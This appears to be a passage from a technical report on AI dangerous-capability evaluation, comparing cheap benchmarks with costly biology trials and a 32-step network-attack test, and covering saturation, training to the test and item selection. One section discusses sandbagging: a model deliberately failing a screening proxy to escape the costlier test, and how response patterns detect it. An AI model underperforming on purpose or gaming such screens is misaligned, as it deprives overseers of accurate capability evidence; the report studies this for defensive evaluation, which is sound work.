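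The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder. But Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the 69% success rate in cell culture raises concern more than the 5% rate for the whole sequence reduces it.

### Short hacking exercises and the 32-step network

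Cybersecurity evaluators have an easier job because an agent can attempt the costly test repeatedly without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects results for six models on *The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step network attack. The last column below adds the 95% confidence interval for each completion rate. All models had 100 million tokens per attempt except GPT-4o, which had 10 million.

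| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions | 95% interval for completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

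The paper lists Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps beside the later result of 6 complete runs out of 10, but the average probably belongs to the earlier version. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps. Six complete runs would account for 192 of them, leaving seven for each failed run, which is fewer than Claude Opus 4.5 managed. With three complete runs, the failed ones would average about 18 steps, which is far more plausible.

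If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, ten runs of each would still produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. The paper puts the completion rates of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex below 5%, but the models' results are compatible with rates several times as high. A cheap test could therefore predict the true completion rates perfectly and still appear to make mistakes.

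The paper doesn't show whether short exercises predicted which models would complete the network, because it gives short-task scores for only two of the six. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, and GPT-5.5 solved 81.8% of a selection from CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos Preview did better on the network despite its lower percentage, but the two percentages can't be compared because they come from different tests.

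An evaluator who used the 73% success rate on expert exercises to predict the network attack could have wrongly ruled it out. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert exercise and one failure ended the attack, the chance of completing the network would be 0.73^32, or about 1 in 24,000. Mythos Preview completed the network repeatedly. Most steps must be easier than an expert exercise, and an agent in a long run can notice that something has failed and try again.

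Scores on easy exercises get close to 100% too early to separate the strongest models. If all steps were equally hard, a model would need a 95.1% success rate per step to complete the network 20% of the time, and 98.4% to complete it 60% of the time. A test of 100 exercises could not reliably distinguish these two models, although one would be three times as likely to complete the network. The best score on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, is already about 93%.

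But the steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that completed the network 20% of the time would average about 15 steps. GPT-5.5 averaged 22, so it failed mostly towards the end. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies moving between machines and getting data out as bottlenecks. Short exercises on those two skills would probably predict completion better than a general set. Evaluators could also start an agent partway through the network, but it would then lack whatever it might have learned earlier.

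Average progress on the network itself was a better guide. No model that averaged 16 steps or fewer completed it, and both models that averaged 22 completed it at least once. Measuring average progress instead of completion saves money only if the runs are shorter. But raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so short runs would need to be calibrated against long ones.

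Another obstacle is that hacking skills do not all improve at the same rate. One outside estimate cited in the paper put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, but its lead in finding flaws was less clear. A short test of one skill would have given a wrong estimate of the other. GPT-6 Astra and other models have since overtaken all six.

### A threshold based on the network

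*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that developers strengthen safeguards once a model's completion rate on *The Last Ones*, at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. To prevent the rule from depending on one lucky run, it requires the lower limit of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero.

This requirement has no effect, because the lower limit is above zero whenever there is at least one success (0.25% for 1 success in 10 runs). One lucky run therefore triggers the rule. That may be the right policy for a warning system, but then the main danger is failing to detect a capable model. A model that completes the network 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Evaluators would need 45 runs to raise that to 90%.

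### Why biology has no equivalent test

The same paper found no biology test that could play this role. Such a test would need to be one that is not saturated, that other groups have validated, and that covers the whole path to harm. VCT is not saturated and is widely used, but it covers only part of the path. OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats are saturated. Anthropic's uplift trials, which score the protocols that experts write with and without AI, come closest to covering the whole path, but other groups can't replicate them. Hong and colleagues' trial involves real laboratory work, but omits the beginning and end of the path and takes too long to repeat for every model.

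To show why partial coverage matters, the paper divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

If an attacker already has an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect AI help with planning could multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1.25. If the chance at a practical stage is 1%, help with that stage could multiply the overall chance by up to 100. Existing written tests mostly measure planning and the informational side of laboratory work, where AI help is already large. They measure little of the practical stages, where more help would matter most.

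The formula is less reassuring for the stages that have several routes. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting through at least one is 19%. Laboratory automation could also turn practical problems into informational ones, as the robot scripts in *ABC-Bench* suggest. Evaluators can't check these figures against past attacks, because there have been almost none of the relevant kind.

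Three Claude models have both a VCT score and a result from Anthropic's trials.

| Model | Approximate VCT score | Protocol score with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

VCT scores rose each time, while the result of the uplift trial rose and then fell. But a change of 0.15 could easily be noise, since Anthropic's two published ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by 0.6. Rising VCT scores may also reflect general progress, as WMDP scores largely do. Results from three models by one developer can't establish whether VCT scores track uplift, even in a trial without laboratory work.

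### How developers combine cheap and costly tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* uses automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", as proxies for a capability threshold. It checks their results with "deep dives", which gather more resource-intensive evidence, such as probing by experts or laboratory studies. This resembles the two-stage screening described earlier. If only a high score leads to a deep dive, it has the same weakness, because misleadingly low scores go unchecked.

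In biology, developers have often added safeguards without waiting for evidence from costly tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold but treated the model as High. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. This makes sense when unneeded safeguards cost less than a trial, or when a trial would take longer than the developer is willing to wait.

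The same problem recurs at the next capability threshold, though. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used its tests to rule out Critical, and Anthropic needs to rule out CB-2. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in its uplift trials as a warning sign, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. The trials are too noisy for that result to show whether the model is above or below that threshold.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a test affects the decision at all. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from April 2026, no longer lists in advance which results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and leaves that argument to the report on each model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says the company had no formal cybersecurity threshold in April, so Mythos Preview's success on the network triggered nothing under the policy. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, which completed the network less often,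 as High and restricted access to it. A costly test can be very informative and still be redundant for a developer whose rules don't refer to what it measures.

### Forecasting costly results

Developers could skip some agent tests if general scores predicted the results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. They then applied a two-step method to three agent benchmarks, including Cybench. The method uses a model's release date to predict its rating in a public contest between chatbots, then uses that rating to predict its agent score.

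Developers can use forecasts like these to estimate when a test will saturate, but the forecasts are of little use for judging a particular model. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026, so a forecast based on release dates would be almost the same for both. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that their forecasts may be too low because they leave out gains from letting models run longer, which were large on *The Last Ones*.

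METR proposes that researchers run a laboratory trial about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks, which developers would use for models released in between. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million to create VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the older version of *LABBench2*. A benchmark is far cheaper to rerun, but METR notes that this advantage shrinks if models beat most benchmarks within months. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger barrier than money, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

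Even two trials a year would give researchers only two new data points for comparing written test scores with laboratory results. They could learn more from each trial by giving older and newer models to separate groups, but they would have to recruit more participants.

The schedule also works only if the developer can correct a mistake. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds in December that the model it released in September is dangerous. METR accepts that the proposal doesn't work for releases that can't be undone. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such release, Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and keep. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but users can train refusals out of a downloaded copy. For such a model, a costly test can affect the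 decision only if the developer has the result before release.

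## How a proxy that once worked stops working

METR's proposal to run a laboratory trial about twice a year relies on cheaper benchmarks remaining a good guide between trials, but they may become less reliable. New models can differ from those used to calibrate the proxy, or become so similar in ability that the proxy no longer distinguishes them. Developers can train models for the cheaper test, and a model can deliberately underperform on it. A smaller set of tests can also leave a route to harm untested without the scores showing the gap.

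### New models that differ from the old ones

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 ways of predicting a model's score on a full test from its results on 50 items. They used 19 general benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. First they fitted the methods on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. Then they fitted them on the weakest half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%, which is closer to the situation of a developer testing a new model. The table gives average errors in percentage points for five of the methods.

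| Method | Randomly chosen models | Models stronger than the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points (weighted) | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory, as in *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was one of the best methods for familiar models but one of the worst for stronger ones. The relationship it had learned between weak models' answers and their full scores didn't hold for strong models. Running more items hardly helped, and with 200 the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain score.

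AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is safer because it starts from the plain score. It uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model will do on every item, then lowers the score if the sampled items look easier than the rest. Suppose a model passes 70% of the sampled items, and the predictions average 72% for those items and 68% for the others. The sampled items look four points easier, so the estimate falls to about 66%. If the predictions are uninformative, the estimate stays near the plain score.

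Newer models also cause problems when evaluators choose whole tests instead of items. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models to choose five benchmarks and predict newer models' scores on the rest. On the HELM Lite leaderboard, its main method seemed to work as well for new models as for randomly chosen ones, but part of this success came from predicting that new models are better as a group. For differences among the new models alone, the share of variance explained was 0.31 lower than for random models.

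A proxy's accuracy also varies by developer. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, used scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models from ten developers. Amin then left out one developer at a time, fitted the regression on the others, and predicted the omitted developer's scores. The average error was 9.2 points overall, with 6.5 for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic.

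The coding score was little help in predicting GPQA scores for a developer whose models were missing from the calibration set. The published regression implies that GPQA scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so guessing the average for every model would be wrong by roughly 9 points, about the same error as predicting from the coding score. Only four developers had enough models for this analysis, and developers reported most of the scores themselves.

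The relationship between two tests can change without any new training. When GPT-5.4 used more computing power per answer, its GPQA score rose by 7.8 points relative to the score predicted from its SWE-bench result. A proxy calibrated at one level of computing power may therefore fail at another.

#### Items that favour one family

Differential item functioning means that equally able models from different families find an item unequally hard. In the two-parameter model, an analyst can represent it with an extra term δ for each family:

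P = σ(a(θ − b) + δ).

Suppose two models both have θ = b, so each would normally pass the item half the time. If δ is 1 for the first model's family and −1 for the second's, their chances of passing are 73% and 27%. When a proxy test contains many such items, the same pass mark corresponds to different levels of ability in different families.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for these items in five general benchmarks, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family effects and preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty. They selected items using models from one group of owners and scored models from another, to avoid choosing items that suited the models they would rank.

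The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But many pairs of models from different families changed places when their full scores were within one point of each other. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs reversed, compared with 11% to 25% on random halves of the same benchmarks. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed no such difference. Choosing items by their family effects therefore mattered mainly for close comparisons, such as judging whether a model near a safeguards threshold has crossed it.

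Family bias doesn't explain the whole effect, because close pairs within a family also swapped places more often than under random selection, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

The choice of calibration models can hide these problems. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six models from one family 20 times on each item and looked for items on which stronger models did markedly worse than weaker ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found this pattern in 3.8% of items for the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% for a mixed group of six models. An evaluator who had calibrated on Qwen2.5 alone would have greatly underestimated how often the pattern occurs among other models.

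#### Checking the proxy on later models

The most direct way to check whether a proxy still works is to fit it on older models and test how well it predicts the results of the newest and strongest ones, then repeat the test leaving out each developer's models in turn. Disagreement between prediction methods is also a warning sign. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses this disagreement, along with features of the benchmarks and models, to estimate how reliable a prediction is.

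A proxy that has predicted results well through past changes in models may still fail at the next change. Different prediction methods can agree and all be wrong, because they learn from the same old models. For costly tests, each developer may have only one or two models to leave out for checking the predictions.

Testing for differential item functioning is also limited because analysts first have to match the model families on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* notes that this matching is ill-defined when group membership affects overall performance. If nearly every item favours one family, its models look more able. Matching on one overall ability can also wrongly flag items as functioning differently, as Stewart and colleagues' analysis of HarmBench suggested.

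### Models too similar to rank

A proxy can also stop ranking models well even though its relationship with the target test hasn't changed. In the earlier example, both scores had a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them was 0.9, and the typical error in predicting the target score was 0.44.

Now suppose that the evaluator compares only models whose proxy scores are close together. The part of the target score that the proxy predicts varies less, but the error is as large as before. If r is the original correlation and u is the new standard deviation of the proxy score divided by the old one, the correlation becomes

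r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Statisticians call this range restriction. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the new correlation is 0.27/√(0.19 + 0.073) = 0.53. The last column below gives the chance that the proxy puts two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Spread of proxy scores compared with the original | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
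| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

A lower correlation therefore doesn't prove that the proxy has stopped working. The typical prediction error is 0.44 in every row, and the proxy can still rule out models well below a threshold. If the danger threshold is a target score of 2, a model that scores 1 on the proxy has less than a 1% chance of exceeding it, however widely the other models' scores vary. Evaluators should check prediction errors near the threshold as well as the correlation.

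Saturation is the extreme case, where the proxy scores hardly vary. In Amin's data, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other. With 500 tasks and scores near 80%, chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the order of these five models means very little. Their GPQA scores still differed by up to 9.1 points. Amin also cites a study of 60 benchmarks that found nearly half of them saturated.

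A saturated test can distort an analysis of redundancy. ToxiGen, a test about harmful content, has an average score of 92% in Ai2's data and correlates only weakly with general reasoning (0.40) and safety (−0.32). Its scores have little variation left for other tests to explain, so the weak correlations alone don't show that it measures a separate ability and is worth keeping.

Evaluators can detect this problem by tracking the spread of the strongest models' scores. Amin suggests dividing the top five models' range on an older test by their range on a newer one, and changing tests when the ratio is below 0.2. For SWE-bench and GPQA, the ratio is 0.14. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest of the five scores, and the two tests may measure different things. Recalculating the correlation among strong models also gives an imprecise estimate. With ten models and an observed correlation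 of 0.53, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.87.

### Training for the test

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, distinguishes between an ability, the kinds of task used to measure it, and the particular items on a test. If items leak into the training data, a model can memorise the answers. If developers know only the kind of task, they can still train on similar tasks. Either way, the score may rise more than the wider ability does. Tests that people can build quickly and mark automatically are especially exposed to this. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to raise its score.

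On a dangerous-capability test, inflated scores usually cause false alarms, and if these become common, the proxy no longer saves money.

Training can also make a proxy miss a dangerous capability. A developer whose release depends on a low score could train a model to give wrong answers on the material in a biology quiz while leaving related knowledge intact. The quiz score would fall, but the model might still be able to help with a real project. This could happen without any intent to cheat, for example if the developer uses the quiz to check whether its attempts to remove dangerous knowledge are working.

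#### Private and rotating items

To detect a leak, an evaluator can write new items of the same kind, keep them private, and compare scores. Suppose a model passes 85 of 100 old items and 70 of 100 new ones. The gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 6, so it is probably not due to chance alone. A gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, so an evaluator can't detect a small leak with sets of this size. The new items may also be harder. To check for this, the evaluator should give both sets to models that finished training before the old items became public.

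Even private items leak slowly, because a developer who submits many versions of a model learns something from each score. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the Ladder algorithm, which limits this by reporting a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, with random noise in the comparison. Ignoring the noise, if the best score so far is 70% and the margin is one point, a version that scores 70.4% gets the old result of 70%, while one that scores 72% gets a new result. On a dangerous-capability test, developers may want low scores, so the evaluator would have to restrict reports of small falls instead.

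Evaluators can also use a new set of items in each round. This makes answers leaked from the last round useless, but developers can still learn from the old sets what kind of task to expect. A model trained on hundreds of web exercises will do better on new web exercises too, so its old and new scores will rise together, and evaluators who compare them to check for a leak will find nothing. Varying the kinds of task unpredictably makes such training harder, but it also makes scores less comparable between rounds. To find out whether the training also improved the capability of interest, evaluators have to run the target test on the trained model.

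#### Removing the most informative items

Statistics about individual questions can also help someone weaken a test by showing which ones to remove so that an unsafe model could pass. Ai2 warned that its own method could be misused this way but published the method, arguing that existing tools already allow such misuse and that more transparency about what questions measure is worth the risk.

Suppose a hacking test has 20 items with a = 2 and b = 0, and ten harder items with a = 1 and b = 2. Removing the ten harder items has these effects on the standard error of the estimated ability:

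| Ability of the model | All 30 items | 20 items left |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (average) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| θ = 2 (highly capable) | 0.51 | 0.84 |

A developer could remove a third of the test's items and truthfully report almost no loss of precision for average models, even though the shorter test is much worse at identifying dangerous ones.

An outside evaluator can detect this by recalculating the precision at the threshold before and after the cut. That requires the original items, the results for each, and accurate estimates for the hardest items, which have the fewest recorded passes. The evaluator may therefore not know which items are most informative about a new, stronger model.

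### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is a particular danger for a proxy used as a screen. If only models that pass the proxy go on to the target test, a model can avoid the target test by deliberately failing the proxy.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for sandbagging in patterns of passes and fails. Suppose a model has θ = 0 and takes two items with a = 2, one easy (b = −1) and one hard (b = 1). It has an 88% chance of passing the easy item and a 12% chance of passing the hard one, so it is about 55 times as likely to pass only the easy item as to pass only the hard one. A model that repeatedly fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern for its estimated ability.

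They tested this on HarmBench by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others it applied only to the model's weakest harm category or only when a certain phrase appeared. The cut-off for calling a pattern improbable wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

| Extra caution applied to | Runs flagged |
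|---|---|
| The model's weakest harm category | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Uniform underperformance is harder to detect in this way because it can look like the ordinary behaviour of a model with a different ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one for the same model caught 84% of the uniform runs. This comparison used its own cut-off, so the 10% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to it.

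These rates come from models that refused more requests than usual because a prompt told them to be cautious. The study didn't test models that hide their hacking skill by failing tasks they could do. It also didn't test models trained to avoid detection, which could learn to fail mostly the harder items and so look like weaker models.

Even with these detection rates, many flags would be false. Suppose that 5 of 100 models underperform selectively and the method catches 90% of them. On average, it would flag 4.5 sandbagging models but also 9.5 of the 95 honest ones, so only about a third of the flagged models would be sandbagging. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, for instance by running the target test.

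An earlier estimate is a useful comparison only if the model performed honestly at the time. A new model has no such history, and its abilities may change during training for legitimate reasons. Shortening the battery also makes dishonest performance harder to detect, because ten items give few results in which to find an unusual pattern. A network attack scored only as pass or fail gives no pattern at all, although a record of the steps completed might.

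Running the target test on a random sample of models that fail the proxy gives some protection, because a model that can do the task but failed the proxy might pass the target test. But if the model sandbags on both tests, the results will agree and the check will miss the problem.

### Routes to harm that the smaller battery misses

Two tests can give similar results for every current model and still cover different routes to harm. Suppose a battery has one quiz on viruses and another on toxins. Generally capable models do well on both, so the scores have a correlation of 0.95, and the evaluator drops the toxins quiz. A developer then removes virology papers from a new model's training data but leaves the material on toxins. The model does badly on the virus quiz, so the evaluator concludes that it is less dangerous overall, although its knowledge of toxins hasn't changed.

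The evaluator couldn't have foreseen this from response data alone, because no earlier model had scored well on toxins without also scoring well on viruses. Factor analysis has the same weakness. Ai2 cautions that the abilities its method finds depend on the benchmarks it analyses, so an ability that none of them measures can't appear in the results.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) show how uneven coverage can be. They sorted 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks, including MMLU, by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The table gives their August 2025 counts for some of the capabilities.

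| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

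These benchmarks therefore can't replace dangerous-capability tests, however well their scores predict today's results. But the counts don't show that developers leave these capabilities untested, because the six benchmarks don't include specialised tests such as WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test or AISI's simulated networks, and Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks.

The smallest counts are also uncertain. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions, and its capability labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If only 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a random sample of 597 would contain 0.1 of them on average. The sample therefore provides almost no evidence of how accurately the model labels questions on hacking or weapons.

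Evaluators can check whether a cut leaves any route to harm untested by listing the routes and marking which tests in their battery cover each one. When they shorten a test instead of dropping it, they can keep questions from every subject and weight them as Zheng and Yang do. If ten of 100 virology questions remain, each counts ten times, so virology keeps its original weight in the total.

Such a table can't include routes that nobody has thought of, and a mark in it doesn't mean that a route is adequately covered. The standard error of a score based on 17 questions can be as large as 12 percentage points, and a question may not measure what its label suggests. For example, most of the 9,502 questions on processing several media contain only text that describes a picture or diagram. Evaluators therefore need to read the questions for each important route and check that enough of them require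 the relevant skill.
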